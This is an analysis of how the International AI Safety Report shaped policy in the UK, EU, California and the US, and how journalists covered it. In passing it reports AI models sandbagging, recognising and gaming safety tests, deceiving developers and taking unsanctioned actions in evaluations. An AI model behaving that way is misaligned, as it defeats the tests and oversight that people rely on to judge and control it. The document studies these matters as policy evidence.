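The best evidence that the Report has affected a law comes from California. In June 2025, experts advising the state's governor based their account of AI's capabilities and risks on the 2025 Report, and a law requiring AI developers to disclose more about their models followed in September. Even there, the Report served mainly as a reason to collect more evidence, and the newest test results came directly from the companies. Other governments have circulated, praised or quoted the Report, but there is little sign that it changed what they did.

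### Telling citation from influence

A citation shows only that an official, or someone on the official's staff, knew of the Report. To find out whether the Report changed anything, an analyst can start with a specific finding, such as that pre-deployment tests predict real-world harm poorly, and look for a rule, budget or test programme that reflects it. The analyst should then check the dates, because a rule drafted before the Report came out can't have come from it, and look for other sources that would explain the rule equally well, such as an incident, a system card or an earlier bill.

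There will usually be such a source, because the Report summarises other people's work. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the Report influenced a new law, and then learns that the law makes companies report incidents. A law that the Report had influenced would very probably contain such a rule (say 90%), but so would many laws that it had not influenced (say 60%), because many other people have proposed the same thing. The chance of influence is now

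(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27,

or 27%, so the match has added little.

A distinctive phrase is stronger evidence. Suppose the term "evidence dilemma" appears in half of the policy papers by people who have read the Report and in 2% of those by people who haven't. If it appears in the papers behind the law, the same calculation raises the chance that their authors had read the Report from 20% to 86%. But the phrase is evidence only that they had read it, and they might have written the same law anyway. A convincing case that the Report influenced the law also needs a provision that would have been different without it.

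Copied mistakes can be even better evidence that someone read the Report. Scholars use copying errors in old manuscripts to work out which copy came from which. The 2026 executive summary contains the mistaken claim that one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. If an official document repeats this claim, the claim almost certainly came from the Report or from someone who had read it.

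Evidence from the Report can also reach governments through people, without a citation. An expert who worked on the Report may later draft a law or advise a minister. The Report then deserves some of the credit, but only if it changed the expert's mind.

Sending the Report to a committee or posting a summary online is better described as delivery than as instrumental, conceptual or symbolic use, because nobody has done anything with the evidence yet.

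### United Kingdom

On the day the 2025 Report came out, Kyle (2025), then the British secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, sent a copy to the chair of the House of Commons science committee and promised to place others in the libraries of both Houses. He opened his letter with the government's plans for economic growth through AI. He then predicted that the Report would become "an important resource for policymakers worldwide", but did not mention anything his own department would do differently because of it.

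A year later, on 29 January 2026, the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people. None of the eleven speakers mentioned the Report, although its 2025 edition has a section on loss of control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, quoted Anthropic's chief executive and a December 2025 report by AISI that warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Lord Clement-Jones quoted a warning by Bengio. Others cited the head of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a 2022 survey of AI researchers, and Anthropic's account of a cyberattack that its model had largely automated.

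Two of the speakers thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support. A group like this can give a member of the Lords a short argument, a few striking quotations and a specific demand. The Report's rules do not allow it to make such demands, and its secretariat serves many governments.

#### A citation on publication day

The 2026 Report came out five days after that debate. In the Lords that afternoon, Lord Tarassenko described it as a scientific assessment guided by 100 experts, and said a key finding was that AI was improving faster than anticipated. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he then asked whether it was time for the government to set up a commission on progress towards superintelligent AI, convened by AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI.

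Tarassenko had already supported a commission in the debate on 29 January, so the Report gave him a timely argument for this proposal rather than prompting it. This use is mostly symbolic. The Report may also have had a small conceptual effect, because the topic he wanted the commission to study changed from ethics in January to the speed of progress in February.

Lord Leong, answering for the government, did not say whether it would set up the commission. He said that AISI was testing models for dangers such as self-replication and deception, and had carried out more than 30 such tests "in the last couple of months". Five days earlier, another minister, Baroness Lloyd, had said that AISI had tested more than 30 models, but she did not limit this to recent months, so one of them may have been imprecise. Both treated AISI as the government's main source of evidence. Lloyd added that AISI shares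 its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Ministers with their own testing institute have less need for a yearly synthesis. In Britain, that institute, AISI, may even influence the Report. The 2026 Report cites AISI's tests of whether models can copy themselves, so those tests don't show that AISI learned anything from the Report.

Concern about loss of control has other British sources. On 8 January 2026, the Lords debated a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Politicians are likely to find that warning easier to quote than a scientific report.

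#### The missing bill

The government's promised law on AI would be a better test of the report's influence than speeches. Clement-Jones told the Lords in January 2026 that ministers had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft. Lloyd replied that she could not speculate about legislation and that existing regulators should oversee most uses of AI in their own sectors.

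When a member of the Lords raised AI legislation again on 16 July 2026, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of AISI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, a minister had listed the channels through which Britain works with other countries on AI. The minister included the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and other countries' AI institutes, but not the Report, which Britain commissioned (another transcript from Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

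Two full editions therefore came out without any visible effect on the promised law. The Report may have kept the idea under consideration for longer, but none of these ministers' answers suggests so.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The voluntary *Code of Practice* gives them one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

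Several of its commitments correspond closely to problems that the Report describes:

| Problem in the Report | Commitment in the Code |
|---|---|
| Tests differ from real use | Developers ensure that results are a valid guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the two settings differ |
| Testers fail to draw out everything a model can do | Testers match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model |
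| Models sometimes score below their real ability | Test methods minimise the risk of deception, including sandbagging |
| Developers know things that outsiders do not | Developers give the EU's AI Office all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |

Yet the Code never names the Report. Its drafters were willing to name outside sources, since they refer developers to a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights.

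Other sources could explain the resemblance. The Code requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The drafters attribute this list partly to the AI Act, which came into force six months before the 2025 Report, and partly to unnamed "international approaches". These approaches could include the Report, the Seoul summit statement or both.

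#### The same people

The list of drafters shows the link to the Report more clearly than the text does. Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the chapter on safety and security, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 Report, was a vice-chair. Rishi Bommasani, another of the Report's writers, was vice-chair of the group on transparency. The Commission had appointed the leaders of the safety chapter about nine months earlier, when Bengio and Privitera were still working on the 2025 Report, so ideas could have passed from either document to the other.

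Some of the drafters also had links with AISI. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker mentions that vice-chair Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the institute and that another vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, was there very early. The rule on sandbagging might have come from the Report, from AISI's experience or from research the drafters already knew, and they might not be able to say which themselves.

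In October 2025, three months after the Code, the European Commission released six studies to help officials apply the AI Act (European Commission, 2025). Citations of the Report in these studies would show that it was useful for applying the law, but not that it had shaped the Code.

#### An opening for the Report

The leaders of the safety chapter, including Bengio, evidently thought that the EU needed more than published reports. In a statement issued with the Code, they warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff, less than six months after the EU had received the 298-page 2025 Report.

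The Code offers a simple way to give the Report a formal role. When developers list a model's risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, from a scientific panel under the AI Act, and from any other initiative the AI Office endorses for this purpose. If the office endorsed the Report, companies that had signed the Code would have to consider its relevant findings. This would be clear instrumental use and would not require a new law.

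### California

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits for the most advanced AI models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk. He then asked three scholars to lead a group of experts to propose a better approach.

The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that they "build directly upon" the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and they name it about a dozen times in their introduction. They take from it a definition of artificial general intelligence, an account of what models could and couldn't do, a classification of risks, and the lesson that scores on multiple-choice exams may be a poor guide to how models perform in use.

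They quote the evidence dilemma at length and explain that gaps in the evidence led them to explore measures that would produce more of it, including public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and reporting of harmful events. The British speeches and the EU Code don't explicitly link a finding to a proposal in this way.

#### Test results by a shorter route

The Report had much less effect on the group's choice of test results. Its evidence ended in December 2024, so Bommasani and colleagues took newer results directly from the companies. They quote OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. They also cite the safeguards Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4, and Google's announcement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. They note that evidence about weapons and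 loss of control had grown in the three months since their own draft.

Bommasani and colleagues made mistakes even though they went straight to the companies' documents. They write that o3 outperforms 94% of "expert virologists", without limiting this to the experts who took the test. They also write that Anthropic could not rule out that its safeguards "were not needed", when the company could not rule out that they *were* needed. A recent synthesis that had already checked these results would have helped them, but the First Key Update was still four months away.

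#### From the experts' report to the law

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, told legislators that he had incorporated parts of the experts' report into a new bill, SB 53, according to a transcript from the news organisation CalMatters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 in its July analysis as an attempt to implement the experts' recommendations.

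That analysis quotes the Report's description of the evidence dilemma on its first page to answer critics who thought the evidence too limited to justify regulation. The quotation is a weak answer because it begins with a warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, which is roughly what the critics believed. The bill was already before the committee, so this is symbolic use.

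The next part of the analysis is better evidence of influence. It says Newsom emphasised "the evidence dilemma" when he vetoed the earlier bill, but the words it quotes from him don't include that term, and he wrote them four months before the 2025 Report came out. The analysis uses the Report's idea to make sense of an older political disagreement, which is conceptual use.

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment called it a historic law that fills a void left by Congress. Legislators had already weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns, as a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains. The table shows what happened to four of the experts' ideas during the process.

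| Experts' idea | Bill in July, with the committee's amendments | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by developers | A published safety protocol, and a report on each new model | Kept in a simpler form |
| Checks by outsiders | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits, but large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing risks |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Same deadlines, but some kinds of incident count only if someone is killed or injured |
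| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose work concerns serious safety risks |

The law therefore does more to increase the supply of developers' own test results than to help outsiders check them. A developer can meet the requirement to report on each new model by publishing a system card, as many already did.

Incident reporting best addresses the evaluation gap, because it can reveal harm that tests missed. But the narrower definition of an incident may exclude important cases. Under the final wording, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might cover it.

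#### How much credit the Report deserves

California would probably have passed some law of this kind without the Report. The vetoed bill had already included safety protocols and audits, and Newsom commissioned the experts before the 2025 Report existed. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener presents SB 53 as a way to turn AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties, and that aim is enough to explain much of the law.

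The two groups of experts also overlapped. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, and Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the Report, reviewed the California draft. The California report might have recommended more disclosure even without the Report. The Report most likely contributed a clear and internationally recognised argument for collecting evidence before imposing stricter rules. That argument suited the governor, who had just vetoed a stricter bill.

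The law has since attracted interest abroad. In the House of Lords on 3 February, Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might also require developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Lord Leong replied by describing the government's plans for investment and skills.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. If the department recommended a change and cited a finding from the Report as its reason, that would be a much clearer case of instrumental use than the law itself.

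### The United States government

A lawyer from the US Department of Commerce sat on the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2025 Report. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the new edition but had declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not answer a reporter's question about the decision. Governments never approve the text, so backing the report can mean little more than letting a nominee's name appear in it.

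The panel had 30 countries in 2025, according to Kyle's letter, and 29 in 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. The drop is consistent with a single country leaving, though others could have joined or left in between.

#### Possible reasons

The decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. When Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, he also warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Common Dreams. The Report has no control over AI and makes no recommendations, but an administration that wants to avoid any appearance of global governance might object to it anyway.

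Officials may also have distrusted the process. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. China has a nominee on the Report's panel. Finally, someone in Washington may have objected to a particular finding, but no such objection is public.

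The administration probably did not object to all joint scientific work on AI risk. In January 2026, Baroness Lloyd listed the United States among the members of an international network on AI evaluation that AISI coordinates, and in July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. In June, according to Nextgov, State Department official Jacob Helberg saw potential benefits in working with other countries to identify "real-world harms", such as cybersecurity threats and deepfakes. The Report does something similar. The administration may prefer small technical partnerships, in which it can choose its partners, to putting its name on a document with dozens of others.

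Nobody has publicly explained who made the decision, what the American comments said or whether Bengio changed the text in response. Ireland's panel member recorded his objections in the interim report, where readers could judge them, but the United States left without publishing any.

#### Frameworks that outsiders cannot read

American officials can still use the Report after the withdrawal, but secrecy makes any use hard to detect. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let the government review models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. The voluntary framework for these reviews was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. The public therefore couldn't tell how much, if at all, the framework drew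 on the Report's account of why pre-deployment tests fail.

*What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September. A search found no copy of the accord's text, so it is unknown whether the accord refers to the Report.

### Australia, Canada, China and India

The Australian government has presented the Report to the public carefully. Its page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, lists Australian contributors and summarises the findings. It adds that uncertainty about AI's future highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks appropriately. This is close to a recommendation, although the page also explains that the Report makes none. Neither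 this page nor the government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2025* links any finding to an Australian rule, budget or test.

In China, a research centre at Fudan University published a short notice, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, in which Liu and Yuan (2026) ask whether the world has become safer since the Report's previous edition. The notice shows that Chinese academics were following the Report, but it isn't an official text. India's technology minister endorsed the 2026 Report by writing a foreword to it, but this isn't evidence that India has used the Report in domestic policy. Only a separate search of official documents in Canada, China and India could establish whether their domestic policies cite it.

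A wider survey suggests there may be little instrumental use to find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in jurisdictions without a leading AI developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of their evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

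Few governments in the survey have turned the Report's central concern, the unreliability of tests, into a duty on the companies that run them, which limits how much the Report can have achieved so far. However, the survey does not measure the Report's influence, and laws often take longer to pass than the 18 months between the 2025 Report and the survey's cut-off in July 2026. Schwab and colleagues themselves cite the 2026 Report for the risks of advanced models, so it is a source for researchers who advise governments, even where the governments don't cite it.

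### What governments relied on in 2026

The American executive order of June came four months after the 2026 Report and less than two months after Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in AISI's tests. The order's focus on cybersecurity and national security fits those tests better than the Report, which had judged that AI could not yet carry out a whole attack autonomously. An official who believed that judgment would have had less reason to act. The tests are a better explanation for the order than the Report is, although the timing doesn't prove that they led to it.

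British ministers also relied on direct evidence, referring to AISI's tests in January, February and July. Governments got more such evidence from the summer's incidents. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI alone recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs. A minister who has to decide about a particular model next week needs this kind of evidence, which a yearly synthesis can't provide.

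The Report may still have helped officials to understand what they were told. An official who had read in February that models can recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them would have had better questions for OpenAI in July. Such conceptual use would leave almost no trace in public documents.

The secretariat could look for evidence that governments use the Report by asking each of the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, once a year, for one domestic decision that the Report had changed, with the drafts from before and after. Many would probably have nothing to send, but the writers would learn more even from that than from another count of citations.

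| Case | What happened | Other possible explanation | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: letter to Parliament, January 2025 | A minister sent copies of the 2025 Report | – | Delivery |
| UK: House of Lords, February 2026 | A member cited the 2026 Report in support of a commission | He had supported a commission five days earlier | Symbolic, perhaps slightly conceptual |
| UK: promised AI law | No draft by January 2026 | – | None visible |
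| EU: Code of Practice, July 2025 | Several commitments match the Report, which the Code does not name | The AI Act, AISI's experience, shared authors | Possibly instrumental, but unproven |
| California: experts' report, June 2025 | The evidence dilemma served as a reason to propose disclosure and incident reporting | Shared authors may already have favoured both | Conceptual |
| California: committee analysis, July 2025 | The analysis quoted the dilemma in support of SB 53 and applied it to an older dispute | – | Symbolic and conceptual |
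| California: SB 53, September 2025 | The law requires disclosure and incident reports | The vetoed bill, companies' voluntary commitments | Indirectly instrumental, probably to a small degree |
| US: 2026 Report | The government commented on drafts but declined to back the final text | – | None visible |
| US: executive order and review framework, 2026 | Developers are to offer models for review before release | AISI's tests of new models | Unknown, since the framework was unpublished in September |
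| US: White House accord, September 2026 | Companies made voluntary commitments | Incidents during the summer | Unknown, since a search found no copy of the text |
| Australia | The government published summaries | – | Delivery |
| Canada, China and India | India's minister wrote a foreword | – | Domestic use not established |

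## Coverage in the press

Journalists covered both full editions of the Report, but few described a test, and none of those compared below said how large a test was. In 2025, news agencies and broadcasters brought the Report to general readers. The coverage found for 2026 is mostly in technology publications. Journalists kept more of the qualifiers than the headlines suggest, and they left out the most misleading number in the 2026 press release.

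### How the sample was made

The sample consists of articles found through web searches for two periods, 29 January to 5 February 2025 and 3 to 10 February 2026, plus a few later ones for comparison. The searches favoured free articles in English and did not cover the archives of a fixed set of newspapers, so an outlet's absence from the sample does not show that it ignored the Report. To measure how much of the press covered the Report, a researcher would have to choose perhaps 30 large newspapers in advance and search all their archives.

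Reprints make the stories harder to count. The site of WSLS, a local US television station, ran a story by the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say* (2025). Idaho Business Review ran it as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, and Euronews ran a slightly rewritten version as *AI could pose new risks such as job losses* (2025). AP's reporters made most of the decisions about what mattered in all three versions. If each agency story counts once, the search found seven stories from the first week of 2025. They came from AP, The Guardian, Sky News, The Logic in Canada, Silicon Republic in Ireland and two trade publications.

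Editors chose their own headlines. AP's first sentence listed job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok" as possible extreme risks. WSLS's headline mentioned only an "array of new risks", while Euronews highlighted job losses and biological attacks.

### DeepSeek and the 2025 Report

DeepSeek released R1 in the same month that the 2025 Report came out, too late for the Report to mention it outside Bengio's note at the front. Journalists gave DeepSeek much more prominence. AP mentioned it in the second paragraph, as a sign of the rivalry that made joint American and Chinese backing for the Report remarkable. The Sky News story, part of which survives as Coast FM's *'Godfather' of AI warns arms race risks amplifying dangers of 'superhuman' systems* (2025), opened with an arms race "triggered by recent panic" over DeepSeek.

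Two other journalists used it to explain the technology. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) named R1 and OpenAI's o1 as examples of models that break a problem into steps. Silicon Republic contrasted DeepSeek's low cost with the roughly $100 million cost of training GPT-4.

Some editors exaggerated DeepSeek's role. AFP reported that Bengio, presenting the Report in Paris on 6 February, said DeepSeek had "sped up the race". In a subheading above the same AFP story, Free Malaysia Today said DeepSeek had triggered the race, although AI companies had been competing hard since ChatGPT came out in 2022. An Italian agency story on Espansione TV's site mentioned DeepSeek in its first sentence.

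The stories had some basis for linking the Report to an AI race, since the 2025 Report discusses how competition can lead companies to spend less on managing risk. But a reader could easily have thought that the experts had studied R1. It is unclear whether DeepSeek increased coverage of the Report, because it gave editors a topical reason to run a story about AI but also competed for the same space. The thinner coverage in 2026 does not settle the question, because by then the Report was no longer the first of its kind.

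#### The Chair's opinions and the Report's findings

AFP's headline was "International report warns against loss of control over AI", but most of the warnings in the story came from Bengio. He called for heavier regulation and said he feared that humanity could disappear within ten years. A photo caption in Free Malaysia Today attributed the call for regulation to the Report, although the Report's rules forbid it from making recommendations.

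AP, Hemmadi and Silicon Republic all explained that the Report doesn't tell governments what to do. A year later, Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published on the day of the 2026 launch, marked the passages in which Bengio spoke as a researcher and not as Chair. Other journalists could easily do the same, and Bengio could help by saying which role he is speaking in.

#### What local reporters found

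The two stories with a national angle contain information that is hard to find in official documents. Ciarán Seoighe, whose objections appear in the interim report, told Silicon Republic that the team had dealt with Ireland's concerns about human rights in later drafts, and that an Irish AI ethicist, Susan Leavy, had joined the core writing group. This helps explain why the 2025 Report contains no Irish note of dissent.

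Hemmadi reported that a research programme at Canada's new AI safety institute would try to answer some of the questions in the Report. The programme offered up to six grants of as much as $100,000 each. It is the clearest sign that Canada used the Report, but applications opened the day after the Report came out, so the organisers had probably chosen the topics already. Hemmadi also compared the concerns about biological weapons in the Report with a literature review in which Cohere for AI had concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk. Few other journalists compared the Report with an outside source.

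### Different leads in 2026

An American news magazine mentioned the lack of US support for the 2026 Report in its headline, but the article began with the findings and called the US decision largely symbolic. A year earlier, the United States had given its support, and AP treated that as news.

In both years, journalists wrote about countries "backing" the Report without explaining how little this involved. According to the press release, an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* left out the panel and said that the countries and organisations themselves backed the Report. Readers of the magazine's headline might have concluded that Washington had rejected findings that other governments had approved, but nobody had asked any government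 to approve them.

Other outlets led with different subjects. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology site heise online, led with weak safeguards, and its headline calls existing safety practices insufficient. The Report itself describes risk management as "improving but insufficient", but the article mentioned the improvement only near the end. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) began with the uncertainty about how AI will develop. It was the only article in the sample to point out that the new edition said much less about discrimination, although it wrongly listed the environment among the subjects covered.

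*Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) appeared in China Daily, a state-run newspaper, on 14 February, after a Washington seminar on the Report. The article led with the need for international coordination, described China's AI safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, and did not mention the American decision. The magazine and China Daily each chose the part of the story that concerned their own country. The Report is 220 pages long and neither makes recommendations nor ranks risks, which leaves journalists free to choose what to cover.

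The table compares ten articles, including one more from 2025, *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* (Jackson, 2025), which the technology site TechRepublic published two days after the sample week ended.

| Article | What led | Test result mentioned | Limit on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, in Euronews and elsewhere, 2025 | Extreme new risks | None | AI's plans for weapons may not cover the practical difficulties |
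| Hemmadi, 2025 | Canadian safety research | None | Unclear how far models really reason |
| Silicon Republic, 2025 | The Report's origins and its Irish expert | None | Experts disagree about how soon dangers will arrive |
| Jackson, 2025 | o3's result on a reasoning test | o3's performance against experts | No evidence yet from real-world tasks |
| American news magazine, 2026 | Missing US support (headline) | Virology and mathematics | Abilities are uneven, but no caveat on virology |
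| Transformer, 2026 | Theoretical risks becoming real | None | None |
| BetaKit, 2026 | Uneven abilities | Law and medical exams | Explains the evaluation gap |
| heise online, 2026 | Insufficient safety practices | AI content as effective as human writing | Result comes from experiments |
| Computer Weekly, 2026 | Uncertainty | Clinicians' detection of tumours without AI fell by 6% | Quotes the evaluation gap, but no caveat on this study |
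| Xu, 2026 | International cooperation | None | None |

Five of the ten articles mention a specific result, but none gives the number of people, questions or attempts behind it. The evaluation gap got more coverage than any single test. BetaKit and Computer Weekly both reported it, and BetaKit gave two of its causes: leaked test questions and tests that cover too few tasks.

#### Did the press ignore the Report?

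Within two weeks of the 2026 Report's publication, The American magazine, BetaKit, Transformer and China Daily had all published articles about it, and heise and Computer Weekly probably had too. The website Dear Hueman (2026) was therefore wrong to complain at the time that the Report had produced only "a handful of policy blog posts". It also complained that there had been no front-page headlines.

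The second part may be true, but the sample can't test it because a web page doesn't show where an article appeared in print. However, the search found no news agency story or general newspaper article from the first week of 2026, whereas in 2025 it found coverage by AP, The Guardian and Sky News. This is consistent with a fall in general coverage, although a search of newspaper archives could show otherwise.

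### What journalists took from the press releases

The UK government's 2025 press release called the Report a "global handbook on AI safety". The release contained no test results and described risks only in general terms. It ended hopefully, saying that outcomes depend on what policymakers choose. DIGIT printed several of its sentences almost unchanged, and Research Money's headline, *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*, was close to the release's sentence about agents. AP interviewed Bengio and quoted the Report directly. Because the release gave journalists so little evidence, they had to choose findings themselves, and AP chose the most extreme risks.

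AP reported that AI models could provide step-by-step plans for making biological or chemical weapons, but kept the qualifier that it was unclear how well these plans covered the practical challenges. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* also quoted the warning that scientific evidence on harmful fake content was limited. Jackson reported that AI's technical instructions could surpass plans by experts with a PhD, but left out the doubt about whether anyone could carry them out.

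The 2026 release gave journalists six sets of findings, and they mostly reported the simple ones. heise repeated the adoption figures, including the 700 million weekly users, but dropped the words "at least". BetaKit repeated the point that sexual deepfakes disproportionately affect women and girls.

None of the six articles from 2026 in the table repeated the release's erroneous "top 5% of teams" claim about a hacking contest or the executive summary's erroneous 77% figure. However, some outlets, including Vietnam Investment Review (2026), reprinted the release under their own introductions, so the contest claim still reached readers. Bengio's office could have corrected the claim on 5 February, when it reissued the release through PR Newswire with a quotation from India's technology minister, but it left the findings unchanged.

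The press covered the release's most careful sentence no better than its least careful one. That sentence said companies had added safeguards against biological misuse because tests "could not rule out" the danger, and none of the six articles reported this reason. BetaKit mentioned the safeguards and wrote that it was hard to tell how far they would constrain attackers, which is a different uncertainty. Transformer wrote that AI's scientific abilities had heightened the threat of new biological weapons, a firmer claim than the Report's evidence supports.

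Journalists also simplified the finding that models can recognise tests. The release limited it to "some models", but Transformer wrote that models were increasingly aware of being studied, and the American magazine wrote that they were learning to game safety tests. Neither explained that most of the evidence came from laboratories, which the release had also left out. Computer Weekly attributed the danger of undetected capabilities to AI agents acting on their own, but the Report attributes it to models recognising tests and exploiting loopholes.

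In an extreme example of such changes, The Jerusalem Post headlined a story about the UN Panel's July report *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. According to Xinhua, Bengio had said that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The headline turned a limit on what scientists know into a threat to science.

### A synthesis beside a single experiment

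Journalists could report OpenAI's test scores for o3 directly or from Bengio's note, which allows a small comparison. Jackson's article on the 2025 Report led with o3's result on a test of abstract reasoning. It said that o3 "was assessed" as part of the Report, although OpenAI had announced the scores and Bengio had only passed them on. The article therefore put one result from a two-page note ahead of the findings of a 298-page synthesis, and presented that result with the Report's authority.

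Single studies have practical advantages as news because they can name one product, give one answer and come out as soon as the work is finished. In early February 2025, University of Bristol researchers published a safety study of DeepSeek, which the university announced under the headline *New AI app DeepSeek poses ‘severe’ safety risk, according to new research*. The Report could not have produced a headline like that, given its rules and early cut-off date. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on studies in which models recognised tests and changed their behaviour, eight months before the 2026 Report listed this among its main developments.

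Comparing the Report with a famous experiment is unfair to the Report, because most experiments get no coverage. The 2026 edition has 1,451 references. If ten of them had each appeared in 50 news articles and the rest in none, the average would be about one article for every three references, and the Report has had far more coverage than that. A fairer test would count articles about the Report and about several of the studies it cites, in the same newspapers and over the same number of days after publication.

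The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the breach at Hugging Face to introduce wider research on loss of control in its September brief, released as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief distinguishes what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and doesn't predict a severe loss of control. This is a sensible way to draw attention to a research synthesis, as long as the headline makes the same distinction.

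#### Does attention matter for officials?

Officials can get the Report from ministers or members of the Expert Advisory Panel, without relying on the press. Lord Tarassenko cited the 2026 edition in the House of Lords before most of the coverage appeared. British media gave the 2025 edition far more attention, but nobody mentioned it in the Lords' debate on superintelligent AI a year later.

Press coverage matters more for officials who aren't briefed on the Report, and for the questions that voters and legislators put to ministers. These readers may learn of the Report only from an article of a few hundred words. In this sample, such articles usually described AI as dangerous or uncertain without saying how anyone had measured it. The secretariat could improve on this by building the next press release around one important test and giving its result, size and main limitation in the same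 sentence. Journalists might still cut the limitation, but they would have to rewrite the sentence to do so.
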